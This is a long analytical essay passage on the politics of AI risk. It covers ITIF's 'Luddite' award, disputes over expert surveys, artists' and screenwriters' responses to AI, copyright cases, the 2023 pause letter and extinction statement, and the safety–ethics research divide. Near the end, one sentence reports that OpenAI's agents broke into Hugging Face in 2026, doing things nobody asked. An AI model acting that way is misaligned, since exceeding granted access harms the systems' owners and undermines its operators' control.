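ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, thought it was too early to worry about fully autonomous systems, though he did not claim that AI was harmless in principle. He said such systems were "more like a century than a decade" away, if they were possible at all. Meanwhile, he thought, AI could raise productivity and wages, but frightening stories would delay these benefits by making politicians and the public less willing to pay for research. In the nominee report, quoted by The Kurzweil Library, he warned that the campaign against AI could "dry up funding", except for research on how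 to control it. He asked which legislator would want to be called the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

Atkinson's worry was reasonable, because public fear can hold back a technology, as it did with nuclear power. But his argument depends on the danger being remote. If the danger is real and close, politicians ought to hear about it even if they then spend less.

When ITIF announced the result, Atkinson asked whether Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology but said they had given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse. The award's name implies that its recipients are Luddites, but Atkinson was blaming them for how other people might react. By that standard, a doctor who publicises a drug's side effects is helping the enemies of medicine. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those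 "Luddite" Awards* asks whether the people behind treaties on weapons and the ozone layer were Luddites too.

In June 2016, ITIF repeated that myths about AI could create fears that would undermine AI's progress (ITIF, 2016). *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (Atkinson and Moschella, 2024) set out to refute 40 myths about technology.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Max Tegmark replied to ITIF on 24 December, before the voting had finished. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the open letters that ITIF was attacking. They wrote that "the word has lost its meaning" if Luddites include Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of control theory, who both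 warned about machines more capable than people.

This is a good answer to the charge of hating technology, but it does not show that the warnings were correct. Russell and Tegmark, like Bill Joy, accepted "Luddite" as an insult and denied that it applied to them. They showed no interest in what the English Luddites had wanted, or in the technology critics who had their own reasons to object to ITIF.

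On killer robots, they compared AI researchers to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans had not stopped either field from flourishing. The comparison works for autonomous weapons because a ban on them would not restrict other AI research. It would be a weaker defence of a ban on superintelligence, which several AI companies now treat as the main goal of their research.

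But in 2015 they were not asking for such a ban. They wrote that their aim was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure that it could continue. They argued that an accident could damage the field more than any warning. Their example was the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging for several minutes. They also wanted safety research to begin early, because the hardest questions might take decades to answer.

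Atkinson therefore misdescribed what they wanted at the time. He could still claim he foresaw where the argument would lead, because the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and later for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### What happened to the funding

Atkinson's fear about funding proved wrong. Stanford University's AI Index puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, more than thirteen times the total for 2014. Very little of this investment went into controlling AI. The American government also remained supportive, and in 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make AI research a priority. Investors were mainly responding to how well the technology worked, so the investment figures cannot prove that the warnings had no effect.

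Russell and Tegmark were right that AI funding was safe, although some of their evidence was weak. They cited OpenAI's "billion-dollar investment" as perhaps the largest AI funding initiative in history. OpenAI (2015) had announced that its donors had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. In 2024 the company said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

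Neither side predicted that fear of AI would help fund its development. OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 with Musk as one of its two co-chairs, ten days before ITIF nominated him. OpenAI's founders wrote that human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, and that a leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In an email to Musk on 20 November, which OpenAI later published, Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

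### What fame added and what it hid

MIRI had been making the loss-of-control argument for more than a decade with far less attention. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists 13 outlets that covered the January letter, including the BBC and CNBC. Four days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, most of it technical, according to an announcement by CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (Oxford Martin School) describes the 37 projects the money funded.

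However, the press treated even these grants as part of the story about monsters, as in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. The celebrities also drew attention away from the specialists, so Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed eminent people in the field who shared the concern. Reporters also mixed up the letters' requests. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, confused the January letter, which asked for research, with the separate letter that called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

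The most serious distortion was of Musk's position. He had joined Mark Zuckerberg and others in investing $40 million in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he wanted to "keep an eye" on the field. Even Atkinson said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research. People who argued about whether Musk was a Luddite missed a stronger criticism, that he was paying to speed up a technology he had compared to a demon. A technology critic might also have asked who had chosen him and Altman to decide how to build it.

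### The 2016 dispute over what experts believed

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had signed the January letter but thought the fear of superintelligence had gone too far. In 2016 he tried to show that most experts agreed with him. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers sent 193 of its fellows a single question, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

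Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, although he was one of the best-known people worried about AI. They added that most experts also expected dangerous climate change to take decades, yet nobody concluded that it was safe to ignore. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

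Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from estimating how dangerous it would be. But only 29 of the 100 researchers in Bostrom's survey replied, and the 15 per cent covered outcomes that were bad on balance as well as existential catastrophes. Neither survey could show what the whole field believed.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Etzioni told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over the next 50 to 100 years, but not urgent.

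These answers reflect only opinion in 2016, before chatbots could hold a conversation, and expert forecasts have changed a lot since. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had estimated the year before.

Etzioni later proposed looking for warning signs instead of polling experts. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the signs he chose in 2020. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Language models now do well on those tests, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, though not yet everywhere a human can drive.

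## Artists, workers and the proposal to ally with neo-Luddites

In December 2022, digital artists covered ArtStation, a website where they show their work to employers, with protest images against AI art. Developers had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on billions of pictures from the web, often including the protesters' own, without asking or paying the artists. Some artists planned to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law. A few people who feared extinction from AI saw an opportunity, because such a law might slow the whole AI industry.

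Matthew Barnett (2022), an AI forecaster, advised AI safety advocates against the proposed alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, which he posted on 26 December on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. He used "neo-luddites" to mean the opponents of AI art. These artists drew on computers for a living, so they had little in common with Chellis Glendinning, who wanted to dismantle computers.

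### Barnett's case against an alliance

Four days earlier, Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, had complained that people worried about extinction would spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but hardly considered asking anyone to stop building dangerous ones. Barnett sympathised with much of her essay. He didn't mind if safety advocates said that they also wanted delay, for reasons of their own. He objected to campaigning for the artists' policies on the grounds that any delay was "better than nothing". His argument has six steps:

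1. AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. A law that restricts one of them leaves the others free to advance.
2. If the restriction ends, developers can suddenly combine the missing input with everything that has improved in the meantime. Such a jump would probably be more dangerous than steady progress.
3. Restrictions also influence what kind of AI companies build, and some kinds are easier to make safe than others.
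4. The artists choose restrictions that protect artists, so these would improve safety only by coincidence.
5. Some restrictions could do harm. If companies could train only on works out of copyright, a chatbot might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago, and safety researchers might lose data they need.
6. Laws are hard to replace, so a bad early one could keep out a better one.

Steps 3 and 4 apply Bostrom's differential technological development to legislation. Step 5 is weaker because it assumes a much harsher law than the artists wanted. A commenter, c.trout, replied that the artists were asking for consent or payment, and for the protection musicians already had. The makers of Dance Diffusion, a music generator, had been more careful about copyright than the makers of Stable Diffusion, and c.trout saw no sign that this had made Dance Diffusion less safe.

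Barnett also opposed the artists for a reason unrelated to safety. He thought cheap, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable, and that protecting some workers' incomes was not worth giving up a richer world. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

He made one exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, he thought it would be "desperate, but sensible" to help friendly groups pass badly designed laws. Those five years end in December 2027, so his advice did not apply to anyone who expects such an AI by then.

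### Replies from people who wanted to slow AI down

Grace had already answered part of this argument. She wrote that a regulator has to understand a technology to speed it up but not to slow it down, since badly informed rules obstruct things every day. Her example is that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing about 500,000 people a year. The ban is good evidence that rules can hold back even a valuable technology. It also supports Barnett's sixth step, since it lasted about thirty years and may have led to many deaths.

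Grace noticed that people who admire technology find it painful to appear to side with the Luddites. She thought they need not worry, because leaving dangerous AI out of a technological utopia is no more Luddite than leaving out radioactive toothpaste.

The best objection in the comments under Barnett's post was from a user called scasper, who argued that stricter copyright would make image generators more expensive to develop, reduce the income of companies that also work on riskier systems, and set precedents for other kinds of AI. It might inconvenience safety researchers too, but scasper asked for a plausible story in which it held them back more than everyone else. Quintin Pope came closest to providing one, arguing that models learn human values mainly by imitating what people write, so a narrower range of writers would give them a poorer version of those values. But less data would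 presumably also make the models less capable, and nobody in the discussion could say which effect would be larger.

Lauro Langosco similarly argued that the delay was fairly certain and the harm to safety speculative. Another commenter, Dzoldzaya, thought Barnett was imagining a choice that safety advocates would never have. In Dzoldzaya's view, the advocates would be lucky to have any say, would probably be a smaller group than the newly unemployed artists, and would have to settle for whatever the two groups could agree on.

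Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, explained how a limit on data or computing power could be too strict as well as too lax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless project using the best possible algorithms needs 10 units of resources to build a dangerous AI, and a careful project needs 20 to build a safe one. Today's cruder methods might produce a dangerous AI by brute force with 100. A limit of 50 would block the brute-force route but still allow the careful project. A limit of 5 would stop everyone and gain time, but if governments then raised it gradually, they would pass through the range from 10 to 20, where only the careless project can succeed. Kosoy did not claim to know the real numbers and was unsure which conclusion the argument supported.

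Another commenter, Jsevillamol, listed laws that the artists were likely to support: denying copyright to AI-generated images, making companies get permission before training on someone's work, and requiring labels on AI content. Jsevillamol thought labels would help safety slightly and was undecided about the other two. Judging each law separately is more useful than asking whether to ally with neo-Luddites in general. Barnett conceded that he had been vague, and named funding the artists' lobbying group as one thing he would not endorse.

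### Merchant and the labour Luddites

Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) gave the artists' side a history by retelling the Luddite rising as a revolt against factory owners, whom it casts as the technology giants of their day. The Current Affairs interview *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) summarises his idea of Luddism as "questioning who machinery serves". He told NPR that the real Luddites are "anti-technology being used to exploit people", and he often points out that the weavers among them cherished the handloom, itself a machine.

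Others had made the argument before chatbots became popular. Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too*, from 2021, draws on a book by Gavin Mueller and criticises automated Amazon warehouses and Uber's lobbying against labour laws. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) applies the argument to AI. It calls for governments to regulate how employers use AI as well as how companies develop it, with clear rules on when employers may monitor workers and where software may replace people. It also says journalists should stop describing AI development as a race, because ordinary people never agreed to take part.

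Merchant's account, like Hobsbawm's, fits the knitters better than the croppers, and artists today divide similarly. An illustrator who still has clients can bargain over permission and payment, but one whose clients have all switched to an image generator would gain little from knowing that its owner treats people fairly.

His question also leaves out safety advocates' greatest fear, which is losing control of a superintelligence. A worker-owned cooperative could lose control of one just as easily as a corporation.

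Some young Americans now use "Luddite" in another sense. NPR describes college Luddite clubs whose members give up smartphones, and the "Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media in New York in June 2026. These young people object mainly to what devices do to their own minds and friendships, so they are closer to Paul Kingsnorth than to Merchant.

### What the screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. It did not ask the studios to give up the technology. WGAW's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the union's western branch, sets out the terms it won:

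- Nothing that AI produces counts as a writer's work.
- A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The union keeps the right to argue that training AI on scripts is illegal.

The first rule mostly protects writers' pay. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio might generate a bad screenplay with a chatbot and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate. Under the contract, that person counts as the screenplay's first writer and gets the corresponding pay and credit. The studio can still use a chatbot, but it can't pay the writer less by treating the chatbot's script as the first draft.

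Many writers would have preferred less compromise. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, one said that every writer he knew "loathes" AI, but that the union wanted to be "open to the future" in case the tools became useful for tasks like research. The screenwriters could win such terms by bargaining because, unlike the knitters, they had a strike fund and a legal union, and the studios could not make television without them.

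The contract can't stop a studio from commissioning fewer scripts, and it doesn't bind the companies that build AI models, because they were not part of the negotiations. It therefore did almost nothing to slow AI down. The contract's protections also depend on studios continuing to need writers. An AI that could do the whole job would take away most of the union's power to strike, so the union has a reason of its own to care how capable these systems become.

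In April 2026, Writers Guild members ratified a new four-year contract with 90.4 per cent of the vote, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*. It keeps the 2023 terms and adds a modest requirement that studios notify the union in writing when they license scripts for training a commercial AI system, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the studios did not promise to pay anything. The union's priority was rescuing its health fund, and its western branch was facing a strike by its own staff, who also wanted AI protections. In June, actors ratified a four-year contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers, according to WWAYTV3's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*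 (2026).

### Why labour critics distrust extinction warnings

Many labour critics suspect that talk of extinction helps the AI companies. In a March 2023 newspaper column, Merchant argued that it works as advertising, because a business that believes AI is all-powerful will want to buy it before its competitors do. The talk can also protect employers, because a manager who replaces an illustrator does not have to explain the decision if AI is seen as an unstoppable force.

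The critics also doubt that the technology is as good as its makers claim. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* tells screenwriters that language models do not "know" anything and produce plausible sentences that may be nonsense. Someone who accepts this description will find it hard to believe that such a program could take over the world, although chess programs beat every grandmaster without understanding chess as a person does.

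Critics can call AI a generator of nonsense and still reasonably fear that it will take people's jobs, because an employer may replace good workers with a worse but cheaper machine. That was much of the knitters' complaint about wide frames.

Safety advocates can answer the charge that their warnings are advertising by pointing to their demands. MIRI has called for a halt, which is an unlikely way to promote superintelligence, and its founder was writing about the danger long before anyone had a product to sell. The charge is more convincing against executives who warn of extinction and keep building, though their warnings may be true even if they help sales.

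Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told colleagues that the product was an "existential threat" to publishers because it was "largely substitutive". His messages appear in court documents from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and are quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. His remark supports the labour critics' fear that AI will replace people's work. Because he was not trying to sell his colleagues anything, it also makes it harder to say that claims about the technology's power are only marketing, though it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

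### Copyright as a brake

Copyright protection was more likely to slow AI itself than anything else the artists wanted. In the United States, the question is whether training is "fair use", which is copying that the law allows without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took and the effect on the original's market.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos based on its rival Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. It could have used the decisions themselves, which are free. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". It also counted the harm to the growing market for training-data licences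 against ROSS, an argument that artists and publishers can use in other cases. But the ROSS program only found existing passages, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the court left open whether the same reasoning applies to systems that generate new text or images.

Trial judges have ruled more favorably for the makers of those systems. In 2025, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), one judge decided that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired lawfully but could not build a library of pirated ones. Another ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that large numbers of competing AI-written works might change the result in a better-prepared case. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, in the same month that it raised $13 billion from investors. It agreed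 to destroy the pirated files but not the models.

The New York Times brought the largest case, against OpenAI and Microsoft, in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that the judge had not yet ruled on whether the companies' AI training was fair use. The Trump administration supports the companies and has called AI training "extraordinarily" transformative, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The screenwriters' and actors' unions filed a brief supporting the newspapers in late October.

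No copyright case has visibly slowed the most capable AI systems. The Times has waited almost three years for a decision, and OpenAI has kept releasing new generations of models in that time. OpenAI and Microsoft might be able to afford even a defeat. The publishers are claiming for 10.8 million works, and the legal minimum of $750 each would come to $8.1 billion if every work qualified, roughly what Microsoft earned in a month in its 2025 financial year. Judges can award much more for deliberate infringement. The Times also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles, which would slow the companies at least until they trained replacements on data they had paid for.

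The law Barnett feared has not come about either. Companies can still train on far more than century-old books, and a victory for the publishers would more likely lead to licences than to a ban. Licences would favour companies rich enough to buy them. They might also favour developers in countries with weaker copyright, as Chris Leong warned in a comment on Barnett's post.

The unions' other proposals are milder and could be more useful to safety advocates, some of whom joined unions in signing a declaration on AI in March 2026. The Writers Guild of America East, which represents screenwriters, supports labels on AI content, a duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, and the TRAIN Act, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. The act would let copyright owners demand an AI company's training records. Writers want these records to claim payment. Safety researchers could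 use similar records to check whether a model's training data included test questions or papers on how to make a virus more dangerous.

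## The open letters of 2023 and the dispute with AI ethics researchers

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks, three appeals had brought the risk of human extinction from AI into newspapers around the world: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. AI ethics researchers objected that such fears distract people from the harm AI companies are already doing. Experiments on public opinion have since found little support for this objection, but the researchers also made a stronger one about who is responsible for what AI systems do.

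### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, made public on 28 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety rules to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm.

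The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, and the total later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, pranksters had added the names of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping.

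The letter was friendly to technology. It promised "a flourishing future with AI" and a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. It said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and it compared its proposal to society's decisions to hold back from human cloning and from making heritable changes to human genes.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring this by the total computation used in a training run. It also responded to the worry that other countries would catch up, saying that a six-month pause was too short for that. The institute admitted that six months was also too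 short to set up the regulators it wanted, but it hoped the pause would build the political will to finish setting them up.

No company paused. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk had registered a new AI company in Nevada on 9 March, less than three weeks before the letter appeared. The institute cited some interest from governments, saying that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge its members to adopt ethical rules for AI faster.

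### Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*

Yudkowsky refused to sign. In an essay in TIME on 29 March he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Making one safe could easily take thirty years, he thought. He wanted governments to:

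- ban large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armed forces;
- shut down the large clusters of specialised chips that companies use to train AI;
- limit the computing power that anyone may use for training, and lower the limit as algorithms improve;
- track every such chip sold;
- be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement and at some risk of nuclear war.

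Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded little to AI's benefits. He said he might exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban. He did say that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given new scientific insights. His plan also differs from Kaczynski's because it requires an industrial society to supply air forces, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales.

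The essay came up at a White House press briefing, according to a commenter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another commenter showed it to four friends outside the movement. One thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought.

People on the forum argued mostly about the airstrikes. Some said Yudkowsky was only being frank about what it takes to enforce a ban on something more dangerous than nuclear weapons. One critic replied that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for people who, like himself, put it below 20. Yet a 20 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, so even the critic's figure could justify large risks. The better objection is that bombing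 a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start a war without stopping the research for long.

Yudkowsky added two notes over the next two days. He distinguished lawful force, which backs every law and treaty, from unlawful violence, which he said he did not support. He also denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He meant the risk that a country might retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing a data centre to a conventional attack. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he did not expect anyone to adopt his plan.

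### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on LessWrong, also lists Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google, but notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that had appeared on the March letter.

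The sentence does not mention any benefits of AI or propose a policy. The centre explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. The lack of a policy also explains some of the signatures. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter, which asked their companies to stop some of their work, but they could sign the May statement without stopping anything. The Los Angeles Times asked in a headline in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

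That would not explain Hinton's signature, since he had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. The statement also helped to make extinction a respectable subject for governments. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not oblige anyone to pause, and nobody can say how much the one-sentence statement contributed to it.

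### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The first work cited in the March letter was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that language models string words together according to statistical patterns, without reference to meaning, and that larger models use more energy and absorb more of the prejudice in their training text. The letter cited the paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, although the four researchers did not believe that such intelligence existed.

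They replied on 31 March on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded. Their case went roughly like this:

1. Harm from AI comes from the people and companies that build and deploy it. Talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the product.
2. Such talk also exaggerates what the systems can do, which leads people to trust their output.
3. The letter ignores harms already under way, namely the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.
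4. Regulators should make companies disclose their training data and designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do.
5. The people most affected should have a say. The authors named migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a chatbot's output, and artists whose work companies had taken.

They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society needed time to "adapt" to AI. The race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path", they wrote, but the result of choices that companies made for profit. Much of this argument resembles Langdon Winner's work. The Future of Life Institute did not think the race was inevitable either, since it had asked the companies to pause. But the ethicists wanted to change what the companies were racing for, which a pause would not do.

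The third point is partly unfair. The letter asked whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda, called for watermarks and said unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Bender and her colleagues said they agreed about watermarks. But they were right that the letter did not mention artists or the workers who label data. They were also right to be suspicious of the institute's funding, because Musk's foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, with about $4.2 million.

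On the second point, they were answering an argument that safety advocates do not need to make. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the danger depends on whether an AI is good at finding ways to reach an outcome, not on whether it is conscious. But the first point holds even if the systems become very capable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they did things nobody had asked them to do, but OpenAI had still chosen to run them.

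### Whether one fear crowds out another

On the same day, the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of ignoring present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to jobs and the concentration of economic power as serious problems, and said that these and the risks of advanced AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges". In October it joined Encode Justice, a youth AI advocacy group, in a letter asking for three US policies to address both. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

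Some leading safety advocates do rank the threat to human survival above present harms, though. Silva quotes Max Tegmark as saying, when asked about surveillance, that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he considered digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone refused a job by biased software could fairly call that dismissive, but it doesn't show that the warnings make anyone else care less about the software.

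Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

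This is good evidence against the simplest version of the ethicists' claim. Researchers in Britain found a similar result when they surveyed the same people in April 2019 and June 2020: Covid-19 had barely reduced their concern about climate change. But reading a few headlines is different from hearing about extinction for years. And people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, while legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page.

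Evidence about governments and companies is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful models and told agencies to address discrimination in housing and the courts, so officials can evidently do both. Companies' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities that would make a company add safeguards or stop, are narrower. Silva writes that most cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but have no trigger for racial discrimination. The chip maker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. A company with such a framework can call itself safe while its product discriminates, which is close to what the ethicists predicted. However, companies neglected discrimination before they had frameworks, and anti-discrimination law applies to them anyway.

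### The size of the research divide

If safety were crowding out ethics, the effect should be visible in research, where conference space and funding are limited. Silva counted papers at ten leading conferences and found that safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking ethics that year. Ethics papers almost quadrupled over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, though at the seven general conferences their share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. It is not possible to tell from these figures how much more ethics research would have grown without competition from safety.

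Silva also found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The gap is real, but the 11 per cent figure is too low because the count excluded mentions of catastrophic risk. Silva also found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about deception by AI systems, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous abilities or biological weapons. Most dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. This work may help prevent a catastrophe, but it is also useful to companies that want more reliable chatbots.

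To map co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller searched papers from twelve conferences for 216 terms from the two fields and had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random in the same network. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would produce, though not isolated.

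Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection is fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the figure was still 53 per cent with random labels. Most of the concentration arises because a few academics write papers with a great many people.

They propose three ways to bring the fields together:

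- Shared tests. A model might have to resist users who try to trick it into giving dangerous help and also treat different groups fairly.
- Joint conference sessions and workshops, at which technical and social scientists would have to write papers together and reviewers from both sides would judge them.
- Borrowed methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help ethicists audit it for bias, while ethicists know how to consult the people a system affects, which could help decide whose values it should follow.

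The third idea seems the most promising because each side would gain something it lacks. A shared test would also be useful, but it could not settle whether a company should build the model at all, which is where many ethicists would start.

How far the two sides can agree also depends on what they disagree about, because new evidence can change a forecast but rarely changes what people value. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features many scientists and entrepreneurs. They compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain a bad one, 26 per cent were about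 forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct mistakes and Yampolskiy does not.

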